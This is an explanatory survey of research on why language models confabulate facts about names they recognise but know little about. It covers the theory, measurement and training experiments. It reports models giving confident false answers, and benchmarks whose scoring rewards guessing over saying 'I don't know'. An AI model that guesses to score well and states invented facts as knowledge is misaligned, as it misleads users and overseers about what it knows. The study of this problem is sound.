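# Confabulation about names a language model recognises but knows little about

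## Recognising a name and knowing facts about it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them factual questions about named things such as people, research papers, songs and companies. Researchers call a named thing an entity. Sometimes the chatbot's reply is fluent, specific and false. This is usually called hallucination, but some researchers prefer confabulation, a clinical term for false accounts that a patient gives without meaning to deceive.

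Developers train chatbots to say "I don't know" when they have no answer. One explanation of these errors is that a familiar name stops the model from doing this, even if it learned little about the name in training. The model would then answer whether or not it has the fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles. All three titles and their years were wrong, but the titles suit a computer scientist who works on machine learning. The models had probably learned at least a weak association between Kalai's name and his field.

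### Three states of knowledge

When someone asks a model for a fact about a name, there are three possibilities. The name may be unseen, meaning that it never occurred in the training text. It may be partly familiar, meaning that it occurred in the training text and the model registers it but lacks the fact. The third possibility is that the model has the fact. "Registers" means only that the model processes the name measurably differently from an unseen name.

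In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe three corresponding responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model named basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, declined to name a sport for the unknown "Michael Batkin", and credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Which case applies depends on the question as well as the name, since a model that can name Jordan's sport may well be unable to name the street he grew up on.

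Experimenters cannot directly observe which state applies, so they sort names by something they can measure. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, sorted names by fame, testing the Polish model family Bielik on 42 famous, 42 obscure real and 42 invented names in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, sorted names by the model's answers. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. Neither method isolates partly familiar names, because a model may not recognise an obscure real name at all, and it may recognise a name even when it gets every fact about it wrong.

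A model can recognise a name but produce almost no correct facts about it. Even in the smallest Bielik model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), Brzezinka could use the model's internal activity to distinguish famous names from invented ones almost without error. That model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, did so for 19. The grading was harsh and failed some answers only because they reached a length limit, but under a more lenient scheme the smallest model still passed for only 6 athletes and the largest for 33.

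The line between lacking a fact and having it is also less sharp than the three states suggest. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles of 9,108 research papers and asked who wrote them. For papers with at most two citations, the models named almost no author correctly. But when GPT-4o had to pick the right author list out of four, it scored 79% on these papers after a correction for lucky guesses. Its score dropped when the wrong lists contained real collaborators of the first author, but stayed far above chance. So the model holds some facts that look absent because it can recognise them but not produce them. A researcher using open questions would therefore class such a paper as partly familiar, even though the model would appear to know its authors on a multiple-choice test.

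### What training rewards

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to continue enormous amounts of text plausibly, but the statements in that text aren't labelled true or false. When Lindsey and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku without its chat formatting and gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. Such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport, so a random sport is a plausible continuation even though it is a false answer. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but many facts about individuals do not. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares these facts to pets' birthdays, which a system can't learn to predict from pet photographs, however many it is trained on.

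Later training turns the text predictor into an assistant, and part of it teaches the model to abstain, which means declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge. This is separate from refusing harmful requests. Ferrando and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two openly released models, have documented training their models to abstain. However, most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses a birthday and no chance if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune their models to such tests end up encouraging guesses.

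Some models almost never decline to answer. In 2,520 answers from the Bielik models about athletes, a third of whom did not exist, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply. A follow-up paper, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covered four model families and found only one model, Gemma-4-12B, that declined without special prompting. The internal activity of the others also differed between real and invented names, but they answered anyway. The explanation that a familiar name switches off a habit of declining therefore applies only to models that learned that habit in training.

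### Reading and changing internal activity

While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, but certain combinations do. Researchers call such a combination a feature and picture it as a direction in the space of possible internal states. Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active in response to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and mentions of it in several languages. A known-entity feature becomes active when the model recognises a name, whichever name it is. A "can't answer" feature makes the model more likely to say that it lacks the information.

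Steering means adding a direction to the model's internal state, or removing it, and observing what changes. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Steering can test whether a direction causes a behaviour. If adding a known-entity direction makes a model stop abstaining, the direction affects abstention rather than merely accompanying it.

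A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from the model's internal state. For example, they might train it on the states for famous and invented names, then test it on other names. If it predicts accurately, the state contains the information, but the model may not use it.

Studies usually report how well a probe does as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen famous name higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Middling values are suspect because other factors can produce them. In Brzezinka's athlete set, the invented names were slightly longer, so the number of word-pieces in a name was enough to reach 0.68 with the smaller models. Picking the best of a model's many layers after the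 fact also raises the AUROC. Even with the labels shuffled at random, it reached 0.70 to 0.74 in one trial out of twenty.

### Standing in for exposure

A model should be more familiar with a name the more often it occurred in the training text. Most developers keep that text secret, so outsiders use other measures. For people and places, they use Wikipedia page views or sitelinks, the number of language editions of Wikipedia and its sister sites that have a page on the subject. Brzezinka found the two interchangeable in a pilot. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines both with several other measures, such as the length of the Wikipedia page.

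Citation count is the usual proxy for how often a research paper appears in training text. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, assumed that the two are related. Zhong and colleagues checked about 6,000 papers and found that highly cited ones had more Google hits on average and occurred more often in two open collections of training text. Papers with fewer than five citations hardly occurred there at all. The checks were noisy, though. An uncited paper called "Is this tragic or comic", for example, returned 49 million Google hits. In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a set of questions about language technology papers, however, the papers behind false answers had nearly the same citation counts as those behind correct ones. Exposure to the title may have mattered so little because the set covers one research field and its questions are about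 what the papers contain.

The most direct test of page views supports them less strongly than its headline figure suggests. The developers of the OLMo models publish their whole training text, so Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could count how often 2,000 entities occur in 7.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The rank correlation between page views and these counts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.76. But the sample included only the 200 rarest and 200 most common of 5,000 candidates of each type. A measure that only separated rare names from common ones, with random order within each group, would already have a correlation of 0.75 on such a sample. Among the rare entities the correlation was 0.10, and among rare people it was 0.003.

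Partly familiar names probably fall among the rare entities or in the middle range that the sample omits, so page views may sort names badly in the range that matters. Citation counts can also mislead, because a paper can collect most of its citations after a model's training ends. All these counts measure how well known a name is, which is a poor guide to how widely any particular fact about it is documented. For example, a celebrated scientist's birthday may appear in only one document.

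### Three error rates

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly, and declines the other 30. The wrong answers are 30% of all questions, 43% of the 70 answers given, and 50% of the 60 questions the model did not answer correctly.

All three figures appear in the literature as the rate of hallucination. OpenAI divides by all questions asked. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, divide by answers given. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide by the questions not answered correctly, among which they include partly correct answers. The choice can change which of two models looks better. *HalluLens* reports how often models declined and how often their answers were wrong, and from those numbers one can work out all three rates for a pair of them:

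| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions asked | 24% | 40% |
| answers given | 56% | 50% |
| questions not answered correctly | 30% | 67% |

Claude 3 Sonnet declined more than half of the questions, so it was wrong on fewer of them, although the answers it gave were less accurate. Scoring only the answers a model gives rewards caution, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points out, while scoring by plain accuracy rewards guessing.

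The same reversal can affect any comparison between partly familiar and unseen names. Testers usually make sure that a name is unseen by inventing it. An invented name has no correct answers, so all specific answers about it are errors, however rarely the model answers. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions about invented names, and its results for obscure real names match the example above. The error rate among answers given is then 100% for invented names and 43% for obscure ones, but the error rate among all questions asked is 10% for invented names and 30% for obscure ones. Dividing errors by the number of questions not answered correctly gives 10% and 50%. This comes closest to a fair comparison because it excludes the questions about obscure names that the model answered correctly.

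Real names of differing popularity raise a similar problem. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by popularity, measured by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall (the share of the facts that it managed to produce) rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision (the share of its statements that were correct) fell from 0.69 to 0.62. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures.

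None of these rates measures how confident the wrong answers were. "Confident" can mean that the answer carried no hedge or that the model assigned it a high probability, and an answer can meet one condition without the other. "Confabulation" also has more than one meaning. Broadly, it is any fluent, specific and false answer that a model gives as if it remembered it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word only for errors that no rewording of the question corrects and where the model never expresses uncertainty under any wording. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". A false answer about a partly familiar name could be either, or neither if one wording in thirty produces an "I don't know". The broad sense is better for comparing names because few studies have tested the rewordings that the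 narrow sense requires.

Two questions remain open: whether a model makes confident errors more often on partly familiar names than on unseen ones, and which kind of name accounts for more confident errors in total. The answers may differ, because the total also depends on how often people ask about each kind. Suppose that 5 questions in 100 concern unseen names and the model gets 60% of them wrong, while 30 concern partly familiar names and it gets 30% of those wrong. The error rate is twice as high for unseen names, but the model makes 3 errors on them and 9 on partly familiar names. A benchmark's designers choose its mix of names, so its totals cannot show which kind causes more errors in ordinary use.

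## Theory: why partly familiar names invite guessing

A model can produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a minimum rate at which this happens for one kind of fact. OpenAI's 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know", and added an argument about why the errors survive later training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised both the proof and the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. None of these proofs includes a term for how familiar a name is, so applying them to partly familiar names takes a further step.

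### Facts seen exactly once

The proofs concern arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Birthdays are one example. Another, from Kalai and Vempala, is that somebody had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The OpenAI team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. The birthday may have been missing from the training text.

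How often a model encounters such gaps depends on how much the training text left out, which a method devised by Alan Turing can estimate. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would give birthdays missing from the training text.

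A pretrained model imitates its sources, so about 20% of the birthdays it states should also be new to it. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model has no information about them. Facts that occur once, called singletons or monofacts, therefore provide an estimate of the share of facts that do not occur at all. The model may well remember the singletons themselves.

### The lower bound

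In the *Nature* version, the training data consist of N examples. Each pairs a question with either its one correct answer or "I don't know", and the correct answer is a random pick from a list of equally likely candidates. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the probability of a wrong answer when questions come up as often as they do in the source of the training data.
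- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.
- K is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). For birthdays it is 364.
- ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The term that contains it allows for chance in the sampling and shrinks as the data grow.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/K. δ is the gap between how often the model produces such replies and how often they occur in the source of the training data.

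For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a hundred million training examples, the K term subtracts about half a percentage point and the N term about one and a half, so a model with δ = 0 must answer wrongly at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model gets close to this minimum, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example.

The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a reply as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/K. The classifier is tested on an even mix of true replies and random false ones. Apart from the small corrections in the formula, the model's own error rate is at least twice the classifier's. If the training data never answered a question, nothing in the trained model can depend on the answer, which might as well have been picked at random after training ended. The classifier can then do no better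 than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time, so the model's error rate on such questions is about 100%.

The result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected probability. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from the stronger claim that its error rate roughly equals the share of unseen facts. Without the equal-probability assumption, the correction term grows with the size of the corpus, and for a large enough corpus the guarantee disappears.

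*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) drops the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In scientific discovery, known facts make some untested hypotheses much more plausible than others. If each plausible hypothesis has between a 10% and a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws from them will produce between one and nine falsehoods for every truth. The same reasoning probably applies to names that a model partly knows. A model that links Kalai to machine learning can rule out most dissertation titles, which improves its odds of guessing the right one without making any single title likely.

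### What the bound leaves out about names

The bound is based on counts of answered questions, not of names. Kalai's name could occur in ten thousand documents, but if none of them gives his birthday, the theorem applies to the birthday question exactly as it does to one about a person whom no document mentions. A name that occurs only once, in an obituary with dates of birth and death, still provides the model with two facts it could remember. The bound therefore doesn't imply that errors are more common on partly familiar names than on unseen ones.

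The theorem takes as given how often the source text answers a particular question instead of saying "I don't know", and names could matter through this rate. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that comes close to the minimum. It remembers every answer it has seen. On a question whose answer it has not seen, it abstains exactly as often as the source text does and otherwise picks a possible answer at random. If the source text answers such questions 90% of the time for published scientists and 10% of the time for strangers, this model would be wrong on about 90% of the unseen questions about scientists but only about 10% of those about strangers. The ideal model is given these rates, whereas a real one has to estimate them. How familiar the name looks is an obvious cue, though no theorem shows that models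 use it.

The dissertation title fits the singleton bound less well than the birthday does. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and Kalai finished the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. GPT-4o gave the right university but was off by one year, while DeepSeek gave Harvard and Llama gave MIT. A dissertation is usually listed in several places, such as a CV and a library catalogue, so its title probably isn't a singleton. Kalai and Vempala say that errors about publications in general are not statistically necessary, and they suspect that models lack the capacity to store so many titles. Kalai and colleagues likewise attribute invented references to neural networks being worse than databases at storing titles. The singleton bound therefore covers only some of the false answers about partly familiar names.

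### Calibration and abstention

The bound constrains calibrated models, and the chatbots people use may not be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because if rescaling the probabilities on either side of the 1/K threshold would improve its predictions, training is incomplete. Later training optimises for other objectives and may make the model less calibrated. If this miscalibration, δ, is large enough, the bound no longer constrains the model.

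A model can get a large δ by abstaining. Suppose it recalls every answer it has seen and says "I don't know" to every other question, so it makes no errors. By the definition above, its δ is the share of cases in which the source text would have given an answer new to the model. This is roughly the singleton rate, so the bound drops to about zero. OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, and the preprint limits inevitability to base models, which have had only pretraining.

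If a model cannot tell which answers it has, abstaining to avoid errors also means losing some correct answers. A system that abstains on every question never errs, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out, but it is useless, and the problem is to avoid errors while still answering a wide range of questions. Two models with equal knowledge can differ widely in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama was wrong about 30.0% and Gemma about 58.7%. Llama therefore declined 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%.

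Miscalibration allows fewer errors but doesn't guarantee them, and a badly calibrated model may also be wrong more often. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala read this as a trade of calibration for fewer hallucinations, but note that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on trivia questions and found that the effect of reasoning training varied with the method. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone had a gap of 0.156, against 0.114 for its counterpart without reasoning training. Fine-tuning alone also widened the gap, in one case from 0.110 to 0.183, but combining the two narrowed it. The bound therefore gives no usable prediction for a finished chatbot without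 a separate measurement of how the model departs from calibration.

### Tests of the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by controlling how often each fact occurred in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements that each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

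Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and again found more false statements where singletons were more common. Next they deliberately made a model overconfident. In one run with a singleton rate of 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training, and the rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. This supports the δ term in the bound, but in the two GPT-2 models late repetition increased false statements by 8 to 10%, and only early repetition reduced them. The weights of singletons and miscalibration also varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns stopped treating the bound as an equation.

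*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a weaker effect, with repeated examples lowering false statements only modestly and unevenly. The random noise added in privacy-preserving training also causes miscalibration, but in this study more noise meant more false statements. So the effect of miscalibration depends on whether it shifts probability towards facts the model has learned or spreads it more widely.

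*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept is and how often models invented a code for it. The codes come from SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each concept an identifying number, and these numbers are about as arbitrary as facts can be. However, the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a disease that doctors mention daily may have a code that hardly ever appears in print. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the bound.

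Miao and Kearns varied the share of singletons in a whole training set and counted false statements in text freely generated by models that had not learned to abstain. Their experiments therefore don't compare partly familiar names with unseen ones.

### Why grading rewards guessing

If the bound stops applying once a model abstains, something else must explain why trained chatbots guess. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know". They prove that on such tests some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, because whatever the model believes, at least one answer has some chance of being right. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but graders following its guide could still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained false claims.

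Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows what such scoring favours. The last row gives GPT-5-mini's results when they told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
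| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The last row also shows that whether a model answers depends only loosely on whether it knows the answer. One added instruction made GPT-5-mini answer almost everything, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it could not answer correctly.

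To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so each would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough, because the model must also judge accurately how likely it is to be right. Changing the reward during training can also help. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

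The proof shows which behaviour scores best on such tests, but it doesn't show how much the tests shaped any particular chatbot. These benchmarks were in wide use when OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, so the incentive cannot be decisive.

The incentive also doesn't obviously favour guessing on partly familiar names, since a right-or-wrong test rewards any chance of success, however small. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) suggest in *HALLUHARD* that it might, to explain why models abstained more on invented items than on niche ones. In their account, an invented name leaves no consistent trace in the training text, so a guess has no chance of being correct, whereas traces of a niche name put the model in a "dangerous middle zone" where a guess is sometimes rewarded. This is a hypothesis about what models learn from rewards, and the grading proof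 doesn't establish it.

### A worked model of errors against exposure

Simple arithmetic can show one consequence of the hypothesis that familiarity weakens abstention. In this illustration, which uses made-up numbers and is not fitted to data, a name appears n times in a language model's training data. Each mention states a particular fact with probability 0.05, and one statement is enough for the model to learn it, so the probability that the model still lacks the fact after n mentions is 0.95ⁿ. When asked for the fact, the model answers with probability n/(n + 5), whether or not it has the fact, and otherwise abstains. If it answers without the fact, it is wrong. The probability of a "confident error", meaning a wrong answer in place of an abstention, is therefore 0.95ⁿ × n/(n + 5).

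| Mentions of the name | Lacks the fact | Answers | Confident error | Confident error if it always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The error rate peaks at 8 mentions. If the model always answered, the error rate would be 1 for unseen names and fall steadily with more mentions. If it answered half of all questions regardless of the name, the error rate would still fall steadily, but from 0.50. The error rate peaks in the middle only if the tendency to abstain weakens before the model learns the facts. An extra mention raises the error rate only while it increases the chance of answering by a larger proportion than it reduces the chance of ignorance, which here falls by 5% per mention.

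The size of the peak depends heavily on how often mentions state the fact. If half of them do, as might be true of a footballer's sport, the error rate never exceeds 0.08. If only one in 200 does, the rate reaches 0.74 at 29 mentions, compared with 0.19 for the fact in the table.

Errors also depend on how often the model answers questions about unseen names. Suppose it answers half of them, and this share rises towards 1 with more mentions, along a curve of the same shape. Errors then rise from 0.50 to a peak of only 0.59 after 3 mentions, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. The last column of the table applies to a model like Bielik, which almost never declines to answer.

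The arithmetic assumes that whether the model answers depends on the name, not on whether it has the fact. If the model could check for the fact and answer only when it found one, it would make no confident errors, however often it had seen the name. We cannot tell from theory alone which of these is true, or how many mentions a real model needs to recognise a name and how many more to learn a given fact.

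## Training experiments on when names and facts are learned

Researchers who write the training text themselves can control how often each name and each fact appears in it. They have learned a good deal about facts this way, but much less about names.

### Invented biographies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of fictional people. Each person had a unique full name and six facts: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and city of residence. The standard run trained a model with 44 million parameters on about 32 biographies of each of 64,000 people. The team wrote 25 sentence patterns for each kind of fact and held back five per person for testing, so the model could not score by repeating a memorised sentence.

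The model first learned how common each answer was in the whole population. It then stopped improving for a long time and gave much the same distribution of answers for every person. It began to link particular facts to particular people only after this plateau. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the size of the population, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000 people.

Throughout the plateau, the model's attention to the person's name rose at the points where the model had to state a fact. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier word gets when a model predicts the next one. When the team gave a fresh model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. The model had begun to combine the parts of each full name within a few hundred steps, well before it could recall anything about the person. This is some evidence that the model learns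 names before facts, although it doesn't show that the model could distinguish names in its training data from new ones.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Shortly after the plateau, its predictions about these people became worse than predictions based only on how common each answer was, because it had started to favour particular answers without any basis. Suppose there are 100 equally common degree subjects. A model with no information about a person should give each subject a probability of 1%. If it gives 50% to one subject picked at random, it will be right no more often, but its average training loss will rise from 4.6 to 5.2.

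The model therefore became overconfident about people absent from its training data as it learned facts about the people in it. On average, it was still less confident about the unseen people. But that average mixes right answers with wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether the model was more confident in its errors about people in the data than in its errors about unseen people. The unseen people's names were also not entirely new. The team built all names from lists of 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames, so nearly every part of an unseen person's name had appeared in someone else's name during training.

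One run came close to producing partly familiar names. It had 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the rest, or in about 89 biographies each compared with 11 for everyone else. The model answered correctly about the celebrities but got only about half of the facts right for the others. The worked model of errors against exposure assumed that a single statement is enough to teach a fact, which looks far too few for a model like this one. If real models also need many statements, the range in which a name is familiar but its facts are missing could be wider than the worked model implies.

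The number of mentions needed also depends on when they come in training. In another run with 128,000 people, the team trained the model on a smaller group first and then on everyone. By the end, the model had learned 95% of the facts, although each person had appeared in only about 16 biographies on average. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the final model does not retain what it was trained on before the end of the plateau. The model could therefore learn more facts about one name than another even if both appear equally often in the training text, which is another reason to treat page views and citation counts as rough measures.

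### Recall during pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) used six checkpoints of an OLMo model to relate how well the model recalled a fact to how often the fact appeared in its training text. At early checkpoints, the model was more likely to recall more frequent facts correctly, and this relationship strengthened as training went on. The study did not count how often names were mentioned.

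Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal of whether a model is about to recall a particular fact correctly. They report that this signal appears very early in training in large enough models. In the Pythia family, a probe for it reached an AUROC of 0.55 in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.84 in one with 1.4 billion. An early signal about individual facts counts against the idea that a model can rely only on the familiarity of the name.

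The same study found that Gemma 2 2B had partial knowledge of about half the entities tested. For 1,865 of 3,669 footballers, films, cities and songs, the model passed the test on at least one fact and failed it on at least one other. This was despite a lenient test, in which a word of the right answer counted in the model's favour if it ranked among the 500 likeliest. Most experiments compare entities that are fully known with ones that are fully unknown.

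Brzezinka compared two general models with versions that developers had further pretrained on Polish text. Further pretraining strengthened the rank correlation between an internal familiarity score and an entity's popularity, from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. But the Polish text supplied facts along with the names, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Every model learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before it learned to give the answer. At some points in training, the models judged answers well above chance but produced almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, though in one small model it never did.

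Later training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts, while their ability to judge them declined slowly and levelled off higher. A name may therefore be only partly familiar either because the model read too little about it or because the model can no longer produce a fact it once learned. Such forgetting could also explain why GPT-4o could pick from a list who wrote obscure papers but could not name them unaided.

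However, a model can judge an answer correctly without knowing that it is true. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new. They may have accepted any pairing they had seen before, in which case a model can pass a test designed to measure knowledge through familiarity alone.

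### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Training an assistant includes fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, often questions with sample answers. Two studies in 2024 tested what happens when those answers contain facts the model had not already learned.

Gekhman and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), graded each fact by asking the model for it repeatedly with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact "HighlyKnown" if the model always answered correctly and "Unknown" if it never did, with "MaybeKnown" and "WeaklyKnown" in between. The model hallucinated more after fine-tuning when new facts made up a larger share of the fine-tuning data.

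In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses given to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. If so, examples that give specific answers the model could not have known would teach it to guess, and examples that say "I don't know" would teach it to abstain.

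Neither study grades whether the model recognises a name. A fact can be "Unknown" even if the model recognises the person it is about. This must happen often with questions drawn from Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's subjects usually appear elsewhere on the web. A training example that gives a specific answer to such a question pairs a name the model recognises with a confident statement of a fact it doesn't know. Kang and colleagues' result suggests that the model would then also answer confidently when asked for facts it doesn't know about other names it recognises.

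In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the team left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

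Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model used to answer correctly. The model has forgotten the fact but presumably still recognises the name. Their study does not measure how readily the model guesses about facts it never learned.

### Attention to the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, investigated whether the attention a model gives to the name in the question explains these losses. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They further pretrained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the details of 2,000 of them and kept the other 1,000 unknown to it. Then they fine-tuned it to answer questions on 1,000 of the people it had read about and tested it on the remaining 1,000 it had read about.

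In the baseline, every fine-tuning question concerned a person the model had already read about. In four variants, the questions about one kind of fact concerned unknown people instead. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half in every variant:

| Fact asked for | Fine-tuned on known people only | Unknown people used for this kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
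| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Degree subject | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact fell by only 1.5 percentage points on average. On a separate set of questions about real entities, accuracy fell from 19.9% to an average of 16.4%. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned on real facts, and with other models.

All the people in the test had appeared in the earlier training, with 5 to 50 rewordings of each biography, and even the baseline model got nearly half of the facts about them wrong. The study did not ask the model about people who were absent from its training, so these error rates cannot be compared with one for unseen names.

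The team measured how much attention weight the middle and later layers gave to the person's name as the model began its answer. Both this weight and accuracy fell as the share of unknown people rose. When the team added a penalty that kept attention close to its original state, the model lost much less accuracy on the affected kind of fact. Finishing the training with known facts, which made up 20% of the data, restored most of the lost accuracy and raised attention to the name.

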